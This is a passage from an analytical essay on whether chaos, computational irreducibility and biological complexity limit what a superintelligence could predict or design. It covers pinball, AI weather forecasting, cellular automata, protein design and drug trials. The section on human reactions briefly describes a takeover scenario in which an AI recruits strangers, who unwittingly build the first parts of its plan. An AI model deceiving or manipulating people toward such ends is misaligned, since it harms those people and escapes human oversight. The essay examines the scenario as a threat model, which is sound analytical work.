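Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the prediction only slowly. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds 2.3 Lyapunov times, so if τ is one day, an instrument a million times more precise adds about two weeks. Once the model is accurate, more computing power does not extend the prediction. In this respect chaos differs from computational irreducibility, where the obstacle is the number of steps to compute.

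How much chaos limits prediction depends on the Lyapunov time, τ. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but their τ is about five million years, so astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead. A designer has to compare τ with how long the device must behave as planned.

### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives an example with a very short limit on prediction. Three disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, stand at least *L* = 5 centimetres apart on a flat, frictionless table. A ball bounces between them at constant speed.

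Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance *d*. It meets the disk at a slightly different point, where the curved surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*, and reflection doubles it. By the time the ball has crossed to the next disk, it is off by at least

*L* × 2*d*/*R* = 5*d*.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces (5¹² is about 244 million). That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. If the initial error is 10,000 times larger, at one micrometre, prediction fails after about six bounces.

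Heninger argues, mistakenly, that the 12-bounce limit would hold for "an arbitrary intelligence" with a perfect simulation because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. The quantum limit depends on mass, and for an 80-gram steel ball it is around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. The vibration of atoms in the ball and disks would probably make the prediction fail before then. But the mistake hardly affects the argument, since ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

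### A ceiling on intelligence

In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue for a low ceiling on the usefulness of intelligence. They reason that intelligence is useful largely because it lets people predict the results of their actions and plan accordingly, so more of it brings diminishing returns where chaos makes prediction impossible.

The argument works well against stories in which a superintelligence reaches its goal through a long chain of events. In an example from AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, and the effects eventually lead to nanofactories. The AI would have to predict every step accurately, and chaos would make its predictions fail at some point.

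Heninger and Johnson concede that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. The molecules in a gas collide chaotically, for example, and nobody can predict where a particular one will be after a few dozen collisions. But their average effect is a steady pressure, and someone designing a pump needs to know only that pressure.

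In some systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably over time. Others can settle into any of several long-term patterns, depending on how they started. An average calculated for one pattern would be wrong for another, and a designer might not know which one the finished device would follow.

### Prediction and control

Heninger also argues that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan to do consistently well. Critics replied that the best pinball players do consistently well and can keep a ball in play until they are exhausted. According to Heninger's own essay, professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely goes near the disks. An inventor has more freedom than a pinball player, because the inventor can leave out parts that, like the disks, make behaviour hard to predict.

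Even where chaos is unavoidable, someone who keeps measuring and correcting does not have to predict far ahead. Suppose the pinball table had a camera that located the ball to within a hundredth of a millimetre after each bounce, and an accurate jet of air to steer it. The error would grow to about a twentieth of a millimetre before the next correction, and would be no larger on the hundredth bounce than on the first. The X-29, an experimental American aircraft that first flew in 1984, was controlled in the same way. It was unstable rather than chaotic, but its errors also grew exponentially, too fast for a pilot to correct, so its computers adjusted the controls up to 40 times a second.

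Chaos can even make control easier. A chaotic system keeps passing close to repeating cycles without staying on any of them. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed pushes can hold the system on a chosen cycle, because it amplifies the pushes just as it amplifies errors. This requires knowing the cycle first, and experimenters often find it by watching the system run. A designer with a good enough model could calculate the cycle instead, but the finished device would still need sensors.

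Another objection is that the argument would also rule out things people already do. People can't predict pinball, yet they build bridges and land probes on other planets by finding things that are predictable. The argument does not establish how many of these remain for a better mind to find, and Heninger and Johnson don't claim that people have found them all. AI Impacts even considers it unlikely that humans with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, although the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had argued that they could in long-term planning. The calculation is therefore sound as a limit on forecasting, but it provides little evidence about what a designer who can choose the system could build.

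### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Forecasters have checked their predictions against the actual weather every day for decades, so weather provides the best measurements of how chaos affects forecasting skill. The traditional limit for day-by-day forecasts is about two weeks. People usually credit this limit to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, but Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

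Lorenz suggested in 1969 that prediction could be even more limited, because errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones and then spread to the larger ones. In a simple model of turbulence, an error spreads to eddies twice as large at each step, and each step takes 0.63 times as long as the next. If the last step takes a day, all the steps together take only 1/(1 − 0.63) = 2.7 days, even if the error starts in an infinitely small eddy. In such a system, better measurement eventually lengthens the forecast by almost nothing, so even the logarithmic gain is lost. Lorenz later accepted that the 1969 model was too simple to give the real atmosphere's limit. By a 2019 estimate, starting errors one tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

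AI has improved forecasts within this range. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the centre's AI system makes errors 5 to 15% smaller than its physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. If errors double every five days, a 15% reduction lets a forecast reach a little over a day further ahead with the same accuracy. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports a similar gain of up to an extra day of warning. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, by September 2026, DeepMind's model had predicted that season's hurricane tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center.

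Forecasts beyond two weeks are improving much more slowly. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to forecast conditions three and four weeks ahead. Across the first two 13-week rounds, 39 models forecast every variable for at least one full round. Only five models in the first round and seven in the second beat the historical averages for the time of year at both ranges. The winner used machine learning to correct forecasts from a physics-based model. In *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) applied the same correction to an AI model and doubled its average score from 0.03. A score of 0 is no better than historical averages, and 1 is perfect.

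Weather forecasts for six weeks ahead usually give probabilities for a week's average temperature or total rain, and chaos does not rule those out. *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) nevertheless presents a new model as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes a model trained to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It roughly matched the European centre's physics-based forecasts overall and beat them on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

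### Forecasts corrected after the fact

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit more directly. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to forecast weather that had already happened. After each run they compared the forecast with the real weather, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and tried again. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill for about 33 days.

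No forecaster could use this method, because it requires knowing the coming weather. The improved starting conditions might also have compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim used them in another AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

A later experiment made the result harder to interpret. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. Letting the adjustment change every day reduced it by 87%. With that much freedom, a model may just be fitting the weather it was adjusted to match, and Vonich and Hakim now say they are less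 certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit to prediction.

Small errors may also grow too slowly in GraphCast for it to settle whether chaos prevents prediction. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack the explosive growth of very small errors seen in physics-based models. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Small errors grow much faster in the version that moves forward one hour at a time, and its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days.

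This is partly encouraging for simulation, because a model can predict large-scale weather better by ignoring details it could not have predicted anyway. But the AI models learned to do this from about 40 years of weather records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that the models perform poorly on extremes unlike anything in those records, and an inventor of a new kind of device would have no such records.

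### What this means for devices

Engineers mostly build things in which small errors die out. A car's suspension absorbs bumps. In a digital chip, each circuit element takes in a slightly wrong voltage and puts out a clean 0 or 1, so the chip can perform billions of steps without accumulating error. The designer of such a device needs to know its starting state only roughly, so chaos doesn't prevent it from working on the first attempt. The designer's model can still omit an important effect, as happened before some nuclear tests with unexpected yields.

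Turbulence is harder to design around, because engines, aircraft and chemical plants all depend on moving fluids. Engineers usually need only averages, such as the total drag on a wing, but even these can depend on small disturbances. Water in an ordinary pipe becomes turbulent above a certain speed, yet experimenters who removed almost every disturbance have kept it flowing smoothly at more than 40 times that speed. A designer who doesn't know how rough the pipe is or how much the pump vibrates can't calculate exactly at what speed the flow will become turbulent.

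Instabilities can also destroy a device. In the early 1960s, pressure waves in the burning fuel wrecked prototypes of the F-1, the engine that later powered the Saturn V Moon rocket. Engineers could not calculate which designs would be stable, so they set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the part that sprayed in the fuel until the disturbances died out within a tenth of a second. This took about 2,000 full-scale tests. They found a design that could withstand the turbulence without having to predict it in detail, and with a much better simulation they might have needed far fewer tests.

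Some effects depend on surroundings the designer does not control. Smoke, for example, drifts with the wind. A forecaster can estimate how widely it will spread on average, but not the path of a single puff or the wind's direction on a particular day next month.

Human reactions may be similarly hard to predict. According to AI Impacts, chaos in networks of neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second, so even a perfect copy of a brain might soon behave differently from the original. Nobody knows how much this affects decisions, and plenty of human behaviour is predictable. In the *AGI Ruin* scenario, strangers unwittingly make the first parts. The AI would not need to predict what any one of them will do, because it could write to many people and continue with those who agree.

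## Can some processes be predicted only by running them?

Some processes may be hard to predict even for someone who knows the starting state and the rules perfectly, because no calculation reaches the outcome in fewer steps than the process takes. The physicist Stephen Wolfram described this property, *computational irreducibility*, in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). It differs from chaos, which limits prediction because nobody can measure a starting state exactly.

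Wolfram treats physical processes as computations, since both turn a starting state into a later one by fixed rules. He argues that a theorist can skip steps only by using a more sophisticated computation than the process does. If the process can carry out any computation, no more sophisticated one exists, and the theorist generally has to follow it step by step. Wolfram suspects that most of nature is like this. If so, a superintelligence would often have to work through every step of a process to predict its outcome.

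### Two rules worked by hand

The standard examples are *cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change at once according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, writes Rule 30 as

new cell = left ⊕ (centre or right).

The bracket is 1 if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 (or both are), and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two sides is 1. Both rules start here from a single 1:

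| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

For example, after step 1 of Rule 30, the middle cell and both its neighbours are 1. The left side of the formula and the bracket are both 1, so the middle cell becomes 0 at step 2.

Rule 90 has a shortcut because its pattern matches Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it, with every odd number replaced by a 1 and every even number by a 0. A cell's value after a million steps can be found by comparing two binary numbers of at most 20 digits each. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram gives the orbit of an idealised planet as another reducible process. If the planet completes an orbit every 100 days, an astronomer who wants its position in 1,000,030 days can ignore the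 10,000 complete orbits and calculate where it will be after 30 days.

Nobody has found a similar shortcut for Rule 30 or proved that none exists. Without one, finding the middle cell after a million steps takes up to a trillion cell updates. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about the middle column, including how much computation it takes to find a given cell. Condrey proved that the column never settles permanently on 0 or on 1, but it might still end up repeating a longer pattern. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very simple shortcuts by showing that a machine that finds the cell by reading the binary digits of the step number, last digit first, would need at least 8,191 internal states.

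Wolfram concedes on the Wolfram Science website that one normally cannot tell whether a method of computing something is the most efficient possible. So the lack of a known shortcut is weak evidence that a much better mathematician would not find one.

Irreducibility is different from chaos. Rule 30's starting row has no measurement error, and Wolfram stresses that the work remains even for someone with all the necessary information. Conversely, a chaotic process can be easy to predict from an exact starting point. One such process starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops any whole-number part. Any error in the starting number doubles at every step. But if the number is exactly 1/7, the sequence runs 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 and back to 1/7, so after a million steps it will be at 2/7.

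### Pinballs and fluids that compute

The evidence is stronger for systems that can carry out any computation. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes a rule for updating a row of 0s and 1s, in which a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Cook had earlier proved that, with a suitable starting pattern, this rule can imitate any *Turing machine*, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will finish, so no general procedure can answer every question about what Rule 110 eventually does.

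Anyone can predict a fixed number of steps of Rule 110 by running it. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) reports that this task is *P-complete*, which means that if many processors working in parallel could make it drastically faster, they could do the same for every problem an ordinary computer solves quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a speedup is possible, though nobody has disproved it. Smaller savings would still be possible, such as predicting a million steps in a thousand rounds of parallel work.

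Some idealised physical systems can also run any computer program. Quanta Magazine's *'Next-Level' Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes a theoretical pinball machine that Cris Moore designed in 1990. The ball's position encodes the memory of a Turing machine, and the bumpers carry out its steps. No algorithm can decide for every arrangement of bumpers whether the ball will ever come out. *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda and colleagues, 2020) describes a steady flow of a fluid without viscosity in which a drifting particle's path carries out the computation. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to viscous fluids.

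Nobody could build any of these. Moore's ball needs a position with unlimited decimal places, and the fluids flow through specially shaped curved spaces. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a version in ordinary flat space, but it needs infinite energy. Real systems also have noise, which limits how much information they can store. If random vibrations blur a ball's position by a millionth of the table's width, the position can hold only about 20 bits. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) provides evidence that a system with such limited memory can perform only computations that need correspondingly little memory.

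### A question about materials that no algorithm can answer

The *spectral gap* of a material is the least energy needed to lift it out of its ground state. In some materials this gap shrinks to zero as the sample grows, which greatly changes their behavior at low temperatures. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no algorithm can decide for every model of a material whether it has a gap.

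They did this by building a computer into a model material, an endless square grid of quantum particles that interact only with their neighbours. They chose the interactions so that the ground state contains a record of every step of a program. If the program finishes, the record carries extra energy, which gives the material a gap, and if it runs forever, there is no gap. An algorithm that could always detect the gap could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which no algorithm can do.

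A finite piece of such a material can appear to have no gap until it reaches a certain size, when a gap suddenly opens. That size can be enormous, and no general method can calculate it. Extrapolating from small samples would give the wrong answer whether the samples were simulated or measured, so the theorem is no reason to prefer experiments to simulation.

Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial" and do not know whether the result would survive small changes to the interactions. The theorem, like the hardness proof for the density functional, does not rule out calculating the answer for a particular material, such as copper.

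Since every real object is finite, a long enough computation could in principle settle any such question about it. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine that the undecidability results "ultimately have no implications for humans". But Moore considers it "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite, and other physicists point out that science depends on infinite models. Oceanographers treat water as a continuous fluid because nobody could track its molecules. That is a good reason to study the theory, but a pump only has to work for twenty years. The more practical difficulty is that a finite computation can still take far too long. A system of just 300 parts with two states each has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible arrangements.

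### Two computers that cannot both be right

Wolpert proved in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* that no computer, even an infinitely fast one, can correctly predict the future of every system outside itself before it happens. The theorem does not depend on infinite systems or chaos. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he showed that such limits hold whatever the laws of physics are.

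The proof resembles the liar paradox. For example, computer A has to predict whether computer B will answer yes, and B has to predict whether A will answer no. If A answers yes and is right, B also answers yes, which wrongly predicts that A will answer no. If A answers no and is right, B also answers no, which wrongly predicts that A will not answer no. At least one of them must therefore be wrong.

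The theorem applies to any computer that could coexist with an equally powerful one. It does not show that mistakes are common, since a computer that failed on only one contrived question would satisfy it. The contradiction in the example arises because the computers are predicting each other. An engine makes no predictions, so the argument gives no reason to think a superintelligence would be wrong about an engine.

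### Ignoring the details

An irreducible process can still have features that are easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such features in the 256 simplest automata, which include Rules 30, 90 and 110. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single value, and checked whether a rule could predict those values without using the details inside the blocks. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

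Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a 1 survives only if both its neighbours are also 1, so a solid run of ones shrinks steadily from both ends. We can therefore predict that a run of 300 ones in the original pattern will vanish after 150 steps, without computing the disordered cells around it.

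This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 they knew to be irreducible, and the easily predicted feature they found in it, that a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the start, was trivial. They found no coarse description at all for Rule 30. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost every automaton has one at a large enough scale. But a coarse description helps a designer only if it includes the property the device depends on.

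Designers can also choose parts whose behaviour is easy to compute. A computer chip can run irreducible programs, so its designer may have no quick way to predict what it will output after a trillion steps. The chip can still work the first time, because the designer only needs to be sure that each circuit element follows its simple rule and that the connections are right.

Irreducibility also limits what testing can establish. MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* summarises a 2026 argument by Wolfram that a program may pass every test and then fail on a later input. A formal proof can guarantee particular properties by using whatever parts of the program's behaviour are reducible. Inventors who test prototypes and those who run simulations face a similar problem, because neither group can try every case.

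### When an experiment takes less work than a simulation

No shortcut can predict an irreducible process, but a designer can still see its outcome in advance if a computer can simulate it faster than it happens. Suppose someone built Rule 30 out of lamps and relays that changed once a second. The machine would take eleven and a half days to reach its millionth step, but a laptop could get there in about a minute.

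McClean, Rubin and colleagues (2021) explain in *What the foundations of quantum computer science teach us about chemistry* that even a quantum computer cannot in general simulate matter in full quantum detail faster than the matter itself changes, and would probably be much slower. They assume that the computer has only as much memory as it needs to represent the matter. It is not known whether more hardware working in parallel would help. Iron can take months to rust, so a complete simulation of rusting might take at least as long.

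In *Sustained growth of quantum circuit complexity in many-body Hamiltonian dynamics*, Lee, Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi (2026) proved that for nearly all quantum systems whose particles interact only with others nearby, the work needed to reproduce the complete quantum state eventually becomes exponentially large in the number of particles. Some quantum systems do have shortcuts (*Fast-forwarding quantum evolution*, 2021), but they are rare among systems with only nearby interactions.

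Engineers rarely need to know a system's complete state. Lee and colleagues also showed that a small region becomes much easier to describe once it reaches thermal equilibrium. The full quantum state of a cup of coffee keeps changing after the coffee has cooled to room temperature, but a person drinking it couldn't notice the changes. The standard formula for reaction rates likewise uses little more than the height of an energy barrier.

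McClean and colleagues emphasise that much of the power of such methods comes from data, because chemists have learned from observation which details they can ignore. A superintelligence could learn this from the literature for familiar kinds of reaction. For an unfamiliar process, it would have to show by calculation or experiment that its simplified model left out nothing important.

The objection is therefore strongest when no reliable simplification exists and the experiment is quick. A small beaker of water contains about 3 × 10²⁴ molecules, far too many to simulate one by one, but a chemist can add something to it and see the result within a minute. By contrast, the designers of a steel container that has to resist corrosion for a thousand years can't wait for the full experiment, so they have to rely on calculation and shorter tests.

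## Can effects in cells and bodies be computed without trials?

By 2008, Yudkowsky expected that a superintelligence would solve protein folding. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, which was far from superintelligent, resolved most doubts about whether this was possible. In a blind test, it predicted the shapes of about two thirds of the proteins roughly as accurately as a laboratory would have measured them. This result is a good reason to distrust claims that a biological problem is impossible to solve. It is weaker evidence that a machine could predict what a new medicine will do in a patient, because a protein's shape is only a small part of what determines the medicine's effect.

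### What a predicted structure leaves out

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. To predict this shape, AlphaFold 2 takes the order of the amino acids and looks up related proteins from other species. Positions that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from about 170,000 measured structures, then gives a position for each atom. Biologists had been collecting those structures in a public archive since 1971, and measuring a single one could take years. The predictions are usually worse for proteins with few known relatives.

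According to *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, Yudkowsky was optimistic partly because evolution has repeatedly found proteins that fold reliably, which he took to mean that folding must have regularities that machine learning can pick up. Critics answer that this doesn't follow, since evolution may have found the easy cases of a problem that is intractable in general. They are right about the logic, but most protein designers also stick to easy cases, choosing compact, stable shapes.

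Even a perfect structure of a drug bound to a protein doesn't show how tightly the drug binds. The cancer drug imatinib binds to a protein called Abl over a thousand times more tightly than to its close relative Src, although it sits in almost the same position in both. Chemists puzzled over the difference for years, until experiments published in 2014 traced most of it to a change of shape that Abl undergoes after the drug binds, which a single structure can't show. Binding strength also depends exponentially on energy, so an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in the calculated energy makes the predicted strength wrong by a factor of ten.

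Newer programs have narrowed this gap. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, predicts binding strength nearly as well as detailed physical simulations and about 1,000 times faster. It learned from a large collection of laboratory measurements.

A protein also has to work inside a cell, where it constantly bumps into other molecules, may stick to the wrong ones, and may get broken down. According to *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, step-by-step simulation of this activity can cover only short periods of a cell's cycle.

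### How many designed proteins work?

Protein design reverses the prediction problem. The designer chooses a target, such as a receptor that a medicine should block, and a program proposes chains that should fold into a shape that fits it. A structure predictor then checks the proposals, and researchers make only the most promising ones in the laboratory.

The share of designed proteins that bind their targets has risen sharply. In 2022 Longxing Cao and colleagues tested at least 15,000 designs for each target, and usually well under 1% of them bound. A year later Joseph Watson and colleagues reported that 19% of the designs from their program RFdiffusion bound. With BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, the average was 46%.

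Hit rates vary widely around the averages. BindCraft's ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the target. Antibodies are harder to design because they bind with floppy loops whose shape is difficult to predict. Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model bound their targets. It found no binder for half of the 52 targets, testing at most 20 designs for each. Aureka (2026), another biotechnology company, announced that it had won a blinded international antibody design competition with a design that beat the best experimental result. That would be impressive, but it's the company's own account, and one best design is little evidence of how often designs fail.

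In all these hit rates, a design counts as a success if it binds, which is an early step towards a medicine. An industrial enzyme must also hold the molecule it binds in exactly the right position, speed up a reaction and then release the product. In 2025 a group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel designed enzymes for a reaction that natural enzymes didn't evolve to perform, and the best were about as efficient as typical natural enzymes. Earlier designs had needed rounds of laboratory evolution to approach that efficiency. The group didn't need to screen large libraries of variants, but it still had to make a number of designs to find out which worked.

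For a protein that only has to bind, this comes close to the moderate version of the claim about superintelligence. One round of a few dozen tests, which can all be run at once, is often enough. A better designer might need fewer. But the programs depend on the archive of measured structures, so decades of other people's experiments have replaced most of the designer's own.

### Predicting how a cell responds

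A medicine is useful only if it changes what cells do. Biologists often track these changes by counting the RNA copies of each gene, which show roughly how active the gene is. They have done this for many cells after turning one gene up or down, and several groups have trained large neural networks to predict the results of experiments nobody has done.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven of these networks with deliberately crude methods. One test used leukaemia cells in which researchers had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the activity of other genes for the remaining pairs. The crude method just added up the two separate effects:

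prediction for A and B together = (level with A) + (level with B) − (normal level).

All seven networks made larger errors than this sum. The sum can't predict when two genes together will have an unexpected effect, which happened in about 4% of the measurements. The networks could have done better on these cases, but none identified them more reliably than a rule that always predicts no change.

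For single genes missing from the training data, no network consistently predicted better than the average response to the other genes. A simple linear model trained on similar experiments on another type of cell consistently beat every other method. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped very little. The networks apparently lacked examples of how cells respond to intervention, and those examples come only from experiments.

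Later comparisons give a more mixed picture. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, reports that large models do win on some newer measures of accuracy and describes the question as open. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VCBench*, found that complex models still don't consistently beat simple ones, and that the ranking depends heavily on the measure. In one test, every method's predicted changes correlated above 0.9 with the real ones, yet the methods were poor at identifying the 50 most affected genes, with an overlap score of about 0.35. In another, a network called CPA predicted the effects of unfamiliar drug compounds. Among the genes that responded, it got the direction of the change right about 81% of the time, but the changes it predicted were less than a third of the true size, which someone choosing a dose would also need to know.

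The largest public test is the Virtual Cell Challenge. A simple regression model first described in 1970 led the 2025 contest for a while and finished 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025). The 2026 contest was harder. Entrants had to predict how six human cell lines would respond to the partial silencing of listed genes, when their only data from those lines came from undisturbed cells, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). A model that predicts the average response every time would score 0, and a repeat of the real experiment would score 1.

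The winner, a team from the sequencing company Illumina, scored 0.44, and the runner-up scored 0.33. Some models now clearly beat the simple average, but they are still far from replacing experiments. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top five teams all started from real experiments on other cells and adjusted the results for the new ones. Other researchers had already silenced 298 of the 300 genes in two other cell lines. The adjustment was the weak part of this method, because the leading models predicted that different cell lines would respond very similarly to the same change (a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89), while the measured similarity was 0.55.

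Illumina (2026) credits its win to its own atlas of measured cells. But the runners-up were two independent researchers without a laboratory, who combined public data from 128 studies. The median score on the practice leaderboard was only 0.07, so good analysis can get more out of old experiments than most entrants did.

AI agents did most of the work on another entry. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, describe how agents directed by people with little experience in the field ran 4,550 experiments on a computer in 34 days. This work raised the practice score from 0.10 to 0.23 for about $7,700, and the entry scored 0.22 on the final cell lines. Some of the later gains came from new datasets the agents found in public archives. The second half of the improvement cost about six times as much per point as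 the first. A superintelligence would presumably get further with the same data, but nobody knows how much information the data contain about responses unique to one cell type.

### Simulating a whole cell

Another approach is to simulate everything in the cell. The most complete attempt so far uses JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists stripped down to almost the minimum it needs to live. It takes 105 minutes to double and has 493 genes and 543,000 letters of DNA (Thornburg, Melo and colleagues, 2019, *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*). *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of its complete life cycle, from the copying of its DNA to its division into two cells.

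The University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that simulating one cell cycle took six days on two graphics processors, about 80 times longer than the cycle takes in the real cell. The main analysis covered 50 cycles and took about 15,000 processor-hours, according to ScienceBlog. The program could run even this fast only because it follows larger molecules instead of atoms. The rates at which these molecules move and react mostly come from laboratory measurements.

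Particle.news' *Researchers Deliver 4D Whole-Cell Simulation That Replicates Minimal Bacterium’s Full Life Cycle* reports that the simulated cells divided within about two minutes of the real ones on average. The team used images of real cells to constrain how the simulated ones grew, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. A more informative test would be how well the model predicts a cell's response to a drug never tested on such cells.

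A human cell has tens of thousands of times the volume of this bacterium. If the computation grew in proportion, simulating one at the same speed would require roughly 100,000 graphics processors and take nearly three months for each day of the cell's life. The largest AI companies have that many processors, but they don't have the reaction rates or even a complete list of the reactions. When biologists made the direct ancestor of JCVI-syn3A in 2016, they didn't know what 149 of its 473 genes did, although the cell would die or grow poorly without most of them. For a single cell, missing data are now probably a bigger obstacle than computing power. A body has about 30 trillion cells, far too many to simulate each one in this way.

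### Medicines in people

Drug developers have the best records of how often biological predictions fail, because every candidate has to go through trials in people. By then it has already looked promising in laboratory and usually animal tests. The trade association BIO and its partners worked out how many candidates advanced from each stage between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Main question | Share that advanced |
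|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe in a small group? | 52% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to help patients? | 29% |
| Phase III | Does it help in a large trial? | 58% |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

Multiplying the four shares gives 7.9%, so about one in 13 drugs that enter trials is approved. Duxin Sun and colleagues estimated in 2022 that 40 to 50% of failures happen because the drug doesn't help patients enough, and about 30% because of side effects.

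Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results for AI-discovered molecules up to 2023. In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, far above the usual rate. In Phase II, four of ten succeeded. That sample is too small to tell whether AI helped, because the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. If both rates held up and later stages had their usual success rates, about 18% of AI-discovered candidates would reach patients, more than double the normal rate, though about four out of five would still fail.

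This pattern makes sense if AI is better at designing molecules than at understanding diseases. The company BenevolentAI used AI to choose a target for treating eczema and developed a drug against it. In a 2023 trial the drug was safe but reduced itching and inflammation no better than a placebo. Rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, has done better so far. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both its target and the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. Only 18 patients were on that dose, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

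Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug whose designers relied heavily on physical simulation of how molecules bind, has gone further in clinical trials. Its maker, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two Phase III trials. The biology was less uncertain in this case because an approved drug already worked by blocking the same protein.

Even with more computing power, BenevolentAI could not have predicted that its target mattered too little in eczema without a model of the disease that included the relevant facts. Some facts of this kind are already on record for other diseases. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs are 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence links their target to the disease. A system that carefully analyzed all the genetic data could therefore avoid many failed trials.

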